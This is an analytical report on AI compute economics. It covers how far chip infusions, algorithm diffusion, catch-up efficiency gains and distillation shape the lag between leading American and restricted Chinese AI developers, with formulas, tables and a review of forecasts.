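Gundlach and colleagues argue from the loss curve that developers with small budgets will end up with nearly the same capabilities as the richest ones. They compare two developers that both start by spending $1,000 on a training run. The first keeps its budget constant, and the second spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold, so the first developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the second's grows 14-fold.

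The gap between their losses widens at first, then narrows, because the large developer soon removes most of its reducible loss while the small one still has plenty left to remove. With an exponent of 0.155, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and shrinks to 0.09 by the tenth year, even though the large developer is by then using more than 300,000 times as much physical compute. With an exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years.

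In the same model, the small developer's lag in months grows even as the two developers' losses converge. After ten years, the small developer has the effective compute that the large one had 4.8 years earlier, and its lag is growing by almost six months every year. The losses converge because each additional year of frontier progress lowers loss by less.

Gundlach and colleagues collected data that only partly fit this account. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have quickly closed in on the best models at any price. But when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the results inconclusive. Scores on a test with a maximum also converge once the best models approach that maximum.

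The other difficulty is that a small gap in loss may mean a large gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, and they treat growth in that amount as a sign of convergence. By their formula, detecting a gap of 0.20 takes about 13 tokens, and detecting a gap of 0.09 takes about 30. Thirty tokens is only a sentence or two, and an AI agent working on a long task writes many thousands. They also find that the large developer keeps its advantage longer on tasks with more steps. If task length keeps rising with compute to the power of 0.45, ten times the compute will always allow tasks 2.8 times as long, so there is no convergence on that measure.

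Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge two further limits to their argument. First, the argument concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what models learn. The ECI frontier rose more than twice as fast after reasoning models arrived, which a curve for predicting text gives no reason to expect. Second, a slight edge can decide who wins in competitive settings. An attacker searches for situations that the defender handles badly, so a model that is better in a few rare cases may win most of the time. The best evidence for this comes from board games, where developers with growing compute can keep pulling ahead, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

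Greenblatt makes a similar point about research, where the best scientists at an AI company achieve far more than the median ones. A lead of half a standard deviation may matter a lot in research but hardly at all in answering routine questions.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute alone may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading. Their conclusion concerns whether followers eventually reach a given level, which cheaper hardware and better methods make likely. Export controls can still delay them. In the model of two developers, the one with the constant budget reaches every level of effective compute later than its rival, and the delay grows with each higher level.

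## How added compute speeds up a developer's own algorithmic progress

New chips allow a larger training run and also let researchers test more ideas, some of which lead to better algorithms. The formula 12 × ln(m) / (g_C + g_A) omits this second gain because it assumes that the buyer's algorithms would be the same with or without the chips. If those algorithms come from the buyer's own experiments, the chips add more months of progress than the formula gives, nearly twice as many in the extreme case.

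### Compute as the input to research

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones had researchers as the input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker replace them with experiment compute, the compute that a developer spends on testing ideas. With X for experiment compute and A for algorithmic efficiency, the model is

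dA/dt = δ × X^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes with more compute. If λ is 1, twice the experiments bring twice the progress. A lower value means that experiments running side by side partly duplicate one another. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ × X^λ / A^β

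Every improvement raises A, which makes the next one harder. A developer whose experiment compute never grew would keep finding better methods, but each year's percentage gain would be smaller than the last.

For g_A to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of experiment compute, and the bottom at β × g_A. If experiments take a fixed share of all compute, experiment compute grows at g_C, and so

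g_A = (λ/β) × g_C

In this steady state, algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth. If physical compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, the ratio λ/β would be ln 3 / ln 4.2, or 0.77.

Economists call this ratio the returns to research, and they disagree about its size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Its own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, but it measures research effort by the growth of laboratory staff instead of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses 1. In the simplest case the ratio cancels, so the disagreement doesn't affect the result.

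### What a lasting infusion is worth

Suppose an infusion permanently leaves a developer with m times the compute it would otherwise have had, and the developer divides it between training and experiments as before. Its compute then grows at the old rate, so its efficiency must eventually return to its old growth rate too, which requires X^λ / A^β to return to its old value. Since X^λ is now m^λ times what it would have been, A^β must end up m^λ times higher as well, which makes A itself m^(λ/β) times higher. Effective compute is then m^(1+λ/β) times what it would have been.

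If the leader's algorithms obey the same law, the frontier's effective compute grows at g_C × (1 + λ/β) a year. Dividing the gain by this rate gives

months = 12 × (1 + λ/β) × ln(m) / (g_C × (1 + λ/β)) = 12 × ln(m) / g_C

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a multiplier of 3.5 is worth 10.5 months. The basic formula gives 5.9 months for the same chips if efficiency grows threefold a year. The extra experiments account for the difference of about four and a half months, because they eventually make the developer's algorithms 2.6 times as efficient. Unlike the basic formula's estimate, the 10.5-month figure does not depend on g_A, the growth rate that analysts know least well.

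The full 10.5 months requires a permanent multiplier, and the multiplier from a single shipment shrinks as the developer's other supply grows. A shipment equal to 2.5 times a developer's existing stock gives a multiplier of 3.5 on the day it arrives, but only 1.6 a year later if the developer's other supply has grown 4.2-fold. To keep the multiplier at 3.5, the developer would need further deliveries that grow along with its other purchases.

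The gain from experiments also takes time. At first the developer has more chips but the same methods. Its research speeds up by a factor of m^λ, then slows again as the easier ideas run out. The equation implies that A^β closes half of the remaining distance to its new path every ln 2 / (λ × g_C) years, which is just under six months if λ is 1 and almost a year if λ is 0.5. The table shows the total gain from a 3.5-fold multiplier, in months of frontier progress.

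| Time since the chips started work | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 months | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 months | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| 1 year | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| 2 years | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Actual gains would come later than this because the equations ignore the time it takes to train and release a model. A better algorithm also raises the value only of compute the developer uses after finding it, so it doesn't improve existing models.

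### What happens when compute stops growing

Most researchers have used such models to estimate the effect of a compute slowdown rather than an infusion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth continues at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. In their model, AI systems that complete month-long software tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute also diminish at larger scale, as their data weakly suggest, week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

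Later evidence counts against the model's assumption that compute is the only input. Under that assumption, the pace of progress can double only if compute growth doubles. METR found that the pace had doubled at Anthropic, and faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker had limited their claim to the period before AI systems take over enough research to speed it up.

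They also added human researchers to the model, using weights from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For OpenAI, researchers get about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and compute gets about one-third. This barely changes the forecast. Halving compute growth now cuts the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year and contributes little to the trend. The estimated gain from a compute infusion shrinks much more, because an infusion adds chips but no researchers. With these weights, 3.5 times the compute eventually improves a developer's algorithms 1.5-fold instead of 2.6-fold, and the total gain falls from 10.5 months to 7.8.

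The AI Futures Project's more detailed *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) combines experiment compute with coding labour and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace a project's entire coding staff. Its developers say that only some of the parameters rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

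In one run of this model, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 if compute grows as expected. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, 12 years after the halt instead of three. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the delay is only about a year, to March 2031, because the developer keeps all the chips it has bought by then and has less progress left to make.

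Progress slows fourfold in the first case because of two effects of similar size. Training runs stop growing, which removes roughly half of progress. The remaining half, algorithmic progress, runs at about half its usual speed on average, because experiment compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. This second effect builds up over years, since the experiments a developer can no longer add would have produced results only gradually. A rougher guess, made without the model, is also that about half of algorithmic progress depends on hardware growth.

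If a share s of the frontier's algorithmic progress comes from compute growth, the second gain from an infusion is s times the four and a half months above. The table assumes that the effects of an infusion and a slowdown are equal and opposite, which nobody has tested.

| How the buyer's algorithms depend on its own compute | Eventual rise in efficiency | Value of 3.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
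| Not at all | none | 5.9 months |
| Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI | 1.5-fold | 7.8 months |
| Half of progress comes from compute growth | 1.6-fold | 8.2 months |
| 70% of progress comes from compute growth | 2.0-fold | 9.1 months |
| Entirely | 2.6-fold | 10.5 months |

The top row also describes a developer that gets all its methods from abroad. The AI Futures Model's parameters imply a slower gain than the earlier table does. Its creators assume, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by 2.5, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. A more optimistic researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute, which would make λ about 0.7.

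### How far researchers can replace chips

The AI Futures Project argues that a talent advantage would do little to make up for China's shortage of chips. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, but the project doubts that it has a talent advantage, since America recruits from all over the world. Supposing that China does have a two- to fourfold advantage, the project compares it with a scenario in which AI systems make the talent pool 1,000 times larger, each of them as productive as the best human researchers. Progress in that scenario speeds up only 25-fold, because there aren't enough chips to test all the new ideas. The project says China's advantage "barely even registers" on this scale.

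The comparison understates the value of talent. If each doubling of talent helped equally, a 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times the talent would imply that a two- to fourfold advantage makes progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The project's later model gives a smaller effect, with 100 times the coding labour raising research effort two- or threefold. Even if the increase is threefold, four times the labour raises research effort only 1.4-fold, as much as 2.3 times the experiment compute would. That would offset about half of a fivefold gap in experiment compute, measured in logs, but would not make the training runs any larger.

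Company budgets are also evidence of compute's weight in research. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, and infers that the company considers compute more important. Cunningham and colleagues formalise this argument by reasoning that a company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's weight in producing research. A six-to-one ratio would give compute six-sevenths of the weight, well above the one-third in Ho and Whitfill's estimate. However, the six-to-one figure seems to cover all of OpenAI's compute, not just the compute used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that staff account for about a third of the cost of developing frontier models, which would give compute a weight of about two-thirds.

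AI researchers also expect compute to limit progress before labour does. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. Even with 900 times the mental labour, the researchers thought compute for experiments would probably hold back progress. Five interviews about a hypothetical are weak evidence, but the answers are consistent with the model's result.

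The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarce input limits output, however plentiful the other is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed.

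Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. They used 27 observations of staff numbers, wages, compute use and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could see how far the companies shifted towards it. The result depended on how they defined the compute input. When they counted raw research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that chips and researchers readily replace each other. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, it was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and would mean that a developer needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions.

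The two answers differ because training runs have grown so fast. Each operation costs less every year, but a near-frontier experiment costs more. Companies have nevertheless spent a rising share of their budgets on compute, as would be expected if researchers could not substitute for experiments.

The data cannot show which definition is right. The researchers had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The size of that ratio doesn't affect their result, but any change in it over the decade would. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the high estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

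Under the second definition, the number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so a developer that increases both 3.5-fold can run no more of them than before. Its algorithms improve no faster, and the added chips yield only the 5.9 months of progress that come from larger training runs. To speed up its research, the developer would have to keep its training runs smaller than the new chips allow. This makes 10.5 months less plausible as a central estimate, even for a developer with no access to foreign methods.

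Developers now also use chips to run AI systems that do part of the research, so the division between chips and researchers is becoming less clear. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. From engineers' reports of a fourfold speedup, they also estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9%, though they think the engineers probably exaggerated. By their estimate of how the index rises with compute, 3.5 times the compute adds about eight points, which at that rate would make the buyer's researchers up to twice as productive. The lower estimate of five points, from the Llama families, would make them up to 1.5 times as productive. A buyer of chips therefore also gets some research labour, which brings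 the gain closer to the compute-only case.

### Scarcity as a spur to invention

The models so far assume that more compute always helps research. Some critics of chip controls argue that a shortage makes developers more inventive. If they are right, an infusion would remove some of the pressure to use compute efficiently, and the gain from extra experiments would be smaller than the models predict.

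DeepSeek is the usual example. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the key-value cache. Its version of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. This removes the need for the second model that developers had commonly trained to judge how well an attempt was going. Both methods save chips, and other developers have adopted them.

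Epoch AI accepts that scarce compute could help in this way. A developer short of compute has to be efficient, and its training runs are small enough that it can risk an unusual design. A company whose runs are many times larger loses many times more when such a design fails, so it tends to keep to proven recipes.

Epoch AI thinks that developers with plenty of compute probably innovate faster. Researchers need a lot of compute to test whether a method still works at large scale, and the most important methods tend to save more compute at that scale. Richer companies also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, though Epoch AI concedes that some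 of these ideas may not have needed much compute to discover.

DeepSeek was also less short of chips than many people think. The AI Futures Project points to later analysis that put the company's costs at about $1.6 billion, not the widely reported $6 million, and says DeepSeek bought many chips shortly before the controls took effect. Its success may therefore be due as much to those chips as to the shortage that followed.

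Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls on a group of the company's competitors, calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". The first part of this agrees with the ideas-production model, but "not a substitute" is too strong, because a developer that doubles its efficiency can match a rival with twice the compute and the old methods. Still, a developer with few chips will find it hard to improve its efficiency faster than a rival that can run many more experiments. By the AI Futures Model's figures, a rival with ten times the experiment compute puts 2.5 times the effort into research, so the poorer developer would have to use its researchers and chips 2.5 times as productively just to find improvements at the same pace.

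DeepSeek's methods are better evidence that a shortage changes what researchers look for. Latent attention reduces memory traffic, which helps a company whose chips have limited bandwidth or that has few chips to serve many users. A developer with plenty of chips has less reason to look for such savings and can work on methods that help only in very large training runs. An infusion would probably shift Chinese research toward those methods without making it less productive.

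## How algorithms spread from leading to restricted developers

A developer that invents all its own algorithms eventually gains 10.5 months of frontier progress from 3.5 times the compute, while one that gets them all from abroad gains 5.9 months. Chinese developers fall between these extremes, since they do their own research but also use methods from OpenAI, Google and others. How much their own experiments matter depends on how quickly the leaders' methods reach them.

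### How methods travel

Algorithms spread most easily through papers and openly released models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed. That share is probably an overestimate, because developers tend to cite their own work more than other people's.

Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. The AI Futures Project says companies lure away their competitors' top researchers and then debrief them for technical secrets. Most of this movement is among American companies. According to an analysis by the data company Zeki Data, reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining researchers while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta are losing ground. Fewer people take this knowledge to China because, as Epoch AI notes, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers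 who go to American institutions tend to stay.

A rival can also learn a good deal by talking to a finished model and reading its model card, which describes how the developer built and tested it. Sometimes just knowing that something works is enough. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put their own effort into it. This is valuable to a developer short of chips, which doesn't have to use compute to find out whether the idea is worth pursuing.

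The last route is theft. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished models but still trails by three to six months through 2028. The project thinks governments could stop much of the leakage, but only with measures that would slow progress. For example, many researchers would quit if governments moved them to a secure military base and banned phones.

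### AlphaFold 2 and o1

The best-documented case of copying from little information comes from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won the CASP14 competition in 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the training compute.

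Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented the method within about two weeks, but Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. Understanding a method can therefore take much less time than releasing a model that uses it. Epoch AI also finds that o1 led the ECI for a little over three months, compared with about a year for GPT-4. This is weaker evidence of copying, because a model also loses its lead when its own developer releases a better one.

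Neither case shows that copying can make up for a large shortage of chips. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing meanwhile. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai probably would not spend so much on experiments if they could get everything they needed by copying.

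### Adding a diffusion lag to the formula

The diffusion lag, d, is the time between a leading developer's first use of an algorithmic improvement and the follower's use of it. Suppose the leader has r times the follower's compute and the follower's algorithms are those that the leader had d years ago. The follower's effective compute is then smaller than the leader's by a factor of r × e^(g_A × d). The frontier's effective compute grows at g_C + g_A, so the follower's lag in years is

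lag = (ln r + g_A × d) / (g_C + g_A)

In this example, a leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the frontier's compute grows 4.2-fold and its algorithmic efficiency threefold a year. If algorithms spread instantly, the follower's lag is ln 10 / ln(4.2 × 3) = 2.30 / 2.53 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months. If algorithms take six months to spread, the follower also misses half a year of efficiency growth, which adds 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.55 to the numerator. The lag is then (2.30 + 0.55) / 2.53 = 1.13 years, or about 13.5 months.

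A six-month delay in the spread of algorithms adds only 2.6 months to the lag because algorithms supply 43% of the frontier's growth at these rates. If compute grew fivefold and efficiency tenfold, algorithms would supply 59% of the growth, and the lag would be 7.1 months with instant diffusion and 10.6 months with a six-month delay.

A constant d, like any fixed gap in efficiency, doesn't change the value of new chips. That value changes only if the follower stops depending on the leader. In the ideas-production model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that relied wholly on its own research would end up 19.3 months behind. Increasing its compute 3.5-fold would leave it 8.8 months behind. Borrowed methods are better than the follower's own if they are less than 19.3 months old before the infusion, or less than 8.8 months old after it.

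The table assumes that the follower uses whichever source gives it the newer methods. The last column shows the value of a 3.5-fold infusion once the follower's own research has had a few years to respond.

| Diffusion lag | Lag before the chips | Lag after | Value of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 months | 5.0 months | 5.9 months |
| 6 months | 13.5 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 12 months | 16.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
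| 18 months | 18.7 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| No diffusion | 19.3 | 8.8 | 10.5 |

Free diffusion therefore nearly halves the value of the chips compared with relying entirely on home-grown algorithms. It also shrinks the original lag by the same proportion, so the chips close 54% of the gap in both cases. A real developer combines its own methods with borrowed ones, so it would do somewhat better than the middle rows indicate.

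A single value of d also treats all methods alike. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post whose author disclaims expertise, argues that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. It attributes much of the other progress to better data and to engineering for particular hardware. Papers describe architectures well, but companies don't publish the expert-written data they buy, and software tuned for Nvidia's newest chips is of limited use on Huawei's. If the post is right, the part of progress that spreads fastest is fairly small.

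The leader's methods may also help a follower less than they help the leader. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs, which help mainly in very large training runs, are equivalent to 7 to 11 times as much compute. Two methods that help at every scale are each equivalent to only about 1.7 times as much. If the leader's methods gave the follower half the efficiency they gave the leader, the follower's lag would grow by 3.3 months, even if the methods spread instantly.

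### How fast the compute needed for a given level falls

Researchers cannot observe d directly for most methods, but they can measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. This rate is called catch-up algorithmic progress.

The 60-fold yearly rate published by MIRI is a measurement of this kind. Its author, Aaron Scher, studied models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he listed every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. A line through these records shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell.

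The compute needed fell about ninefold a year at a score of 20 and 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45. Scher's weighted average is 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. It leaves out scores of 50 and above because they had at most two record-setting models each. The median is 16-fold. Both are far above the older threefold estimate for pre-training. Scher's overall guess, which also accounts for the other literature, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

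He checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it using 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute instead of 8.6 × 10²⁴, an 11-fold saving, or about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and by Scher's estimate it cost about 11 times as much to run. The two models scored very close to each other before their final stages of training. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from reasoning, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

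### The dispute over the measurement

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that a few compute-heavy models drove the result. The developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a performance level, later models that reach it with less compute look like dramatic improvements. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he still thought the average had moved a lot, given that the change really came from removing one model, Grok 3.

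Shah was more worried by the spread in yearly rates, which range from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold using only the most reliable compute estimates. Including less certain estimates, such as Grok 4's, gives a rate above 10¹⁶-fold at one level. He argued that a method this sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter is unreliable. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular number, but that even the low results are generally above the threefold rate he used to believe.

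Shah also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both make later models look better than they are. Scher agreed that these were important limitations, but did not accept that reasoning training was a flaw in the comparison, since the switch to the transformer also counts as algorithmic progress. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost of a capability, but no longer is because of reasoning models. Shah's argument is stronger for estimating the value of chips, because a follower needs chips to run a reasoning model as well as to train it.

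Other evidence suggests lower rates than Scher's average. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their 2025 study and got a central estimate of tenfold a year, with results ranging from twofold to 400-fold. They considered this approach less reliable than their main method, but Scher disagrees because the main method infers the effect of compute from only 12 Llama models. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. Scher treats falling prices as a small reason to lower his estimate.

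By the end of the exchange, Shah and Scher held fairly close views. Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, and his forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall in the compute needed, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

An analyst estimating how long after the leader a follower will reach a particular level can replace g_A with a catch-up rate. Suppose the compute needed to match a model falls k-fold a year from the day of its release, while the follower's own compute grows 4.2-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then needs ln 10 / (ln 4.2 + ln k) years to catch up to that model. That is 10.9 months with k = 3 and 6.2 months with Scher's k = 20. Giving the follower 3.5 times as much compute would bring it to that level 5.9 months sooner with k = 3, but only 3.4 months sooner with k = 20. If the compute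 needed for old capabilities falls that quickly, chips are worth less to a developer that is willing to wait.

The 6.2-month estimate is probably too short. Scher's records come from the most compute-efficient models by any developer, and no single Chinese company sets all of them. The calculation also assumes that the requirement starts falling at the full rate as soon as the leader releases its model. If followers first need several months to work out and test the new method, the lag is longer.

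A follower that reaches every level six months after the leader stays six months behind for as long as both keep their pace, so fast catch-up doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. The follower also can't use all of the same savings to overtake, because some exist only once the leader has produced a working model to imitate or learn from. Epoch AI points out that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer match an existing model with less compute but doesn't give it capabilities that no model has reached yet. To go further, the follower has to rely on its own compute and ideas.

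For this reason, Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with an inefficient model such as Grok 3 and for catching up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An official worried about developers catching up with the best models should give little weight to an average that includes estimates for inefficient ones.

### How the forecasts turned out

Scher and Shah each predicted the smallest amount of training compute with which any model would reach 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9, and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

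| | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

Nobody can settle the forecasts as written, because the index changed. In January 2026 its publisher replaced several of the tests, and the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again on 4 September, less than four weeks before the deadline. It now also publishes the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time and would suit such forecasts better.

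A rough check is still possible. Artificial Analysis reported that DeepSeek V3.2, the December successor to the model in the forecast, scored 42 on the new scale in January. The comparison site LLMBase lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B, released on 16 April 2026, at 43.5, apparently on the same scale. Artificial Analysis reports that the Alibaba model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, while DeepSeek V3.2 uses 37 billion.

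If Alibaba used as many training tokens as DeepSeek, its smaller model took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches Shah's central forecast. If it took as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about the same size, the figure is 7.8 × 10²³. Both values are within both forecast intervals and already below the 1.3 × 10²⁴ that a threefold yearly fall would give five months later. The check supports catch-up progress faster than threefold a year, but it doesn't show whether Scher's or Shah's forecast is more accurate. It also depends on a score copied by a third party and on a model that its developer may have tuned to the tests.

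A later result looks more striking but is less informative. In August, Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. If all 27 billion are active for each token, the same two assumptions put its training compute between 2.8 and 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or more. The model's small size reduces the compute needed to run it, but Alibaba may still have used a lot of compute to train it.

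### Whether the leaders now publish less

Leading American developers disclose less than they used to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. The newsletter also reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped disclosing the size of their training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an industry that withholds key information. In 2025, current and former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had begun delaying papers related to its strategic AI priorities by six months.

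The number of papers has fallen less sharply. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and has since declined by 14%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in papers with industry authors at five conferences, in data through 2024. Paper counts can mislead because many companies now announce their work in blog posts and technical reports. They also don't show whether the missing papers were the useful ones. According to press coverage reposted by the blog Roughly Daily, Chinese firms consistently publish more papers than American ones, so published papers may now help the leaders more than the followers.

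METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks public records for training a small language model and an image classifier as efficiently as possible. It finds no clear acceleration, even though AI systems contributed to some of the records. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The gap may mean that leading developers are keeping their best new methods private, though small public contests may also be a poor guide to frontier research.

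Products could also reveal less to rivals. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and 20% expected public release. If a leader uses a method privately for six months before releasing anything, rivals that learn from its products start six months later. Comparisons of released models would not show this delay, because the leader's own release is delayed by the same six months.

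If d rose from six months to 12, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall from 13.5 months behind to 16.1. The increase would be larger if the leaders' private methods were improving faster. With fivefold growth in compute and 45-fold growth in efficiency, the same rise in d would add 4.2 months to the lag instead of 2.6. A longer d would also make the follower more dependent on its own experiments, and raise the value of a 3.5-fold compute infusion from 5.9 months to 7.3. Chip sales would then help Chinese developers more than they do while American methods leak out within a few months.

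## Training on a leading model's outputs instead of buying compute

Even if a developer keeps its methods private, its customers see the model's outputs, and a follower can train on them. This is called distillation, and it can replace some of the compute the follower would otherwise need. Any estimate of what chips are worth to Chinese developers has to account for it, but the evidence consists of a few experiments on fairly small models and many accusations.

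### What a student model learns

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. In the original form of the technique, the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might assign 92% to Canberra, 5% to Sydney and 1% to Melbourne. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for a token x and q(x) is the student's, training minimises

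loss = −Σ p(x) × ln q(x)

where the sum runs over every token the models know. A developer normally needs its own copy of the teacher to see all these numbers. For *DistilQwen2.5* (2025), Alibaba's researchers used the company's own larger models as teachers for students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained the students on a single server with eight chips.

Customers who pay for access to a model usually get only text. A student trained on text gets only the word the teacher chose, "Canberra", and its loss for that word is −ln q(x). Because the teacher writes each word with probability p(x), this averages out to the same loss as before over a very large number of answers. But a single answer contains much less information than the full list of probabilities, so the student needs more answers. Epoch AI points out that training on text alone is not strictly distillation, although nearly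 everyone in the dispute over Chinese models calls it that.

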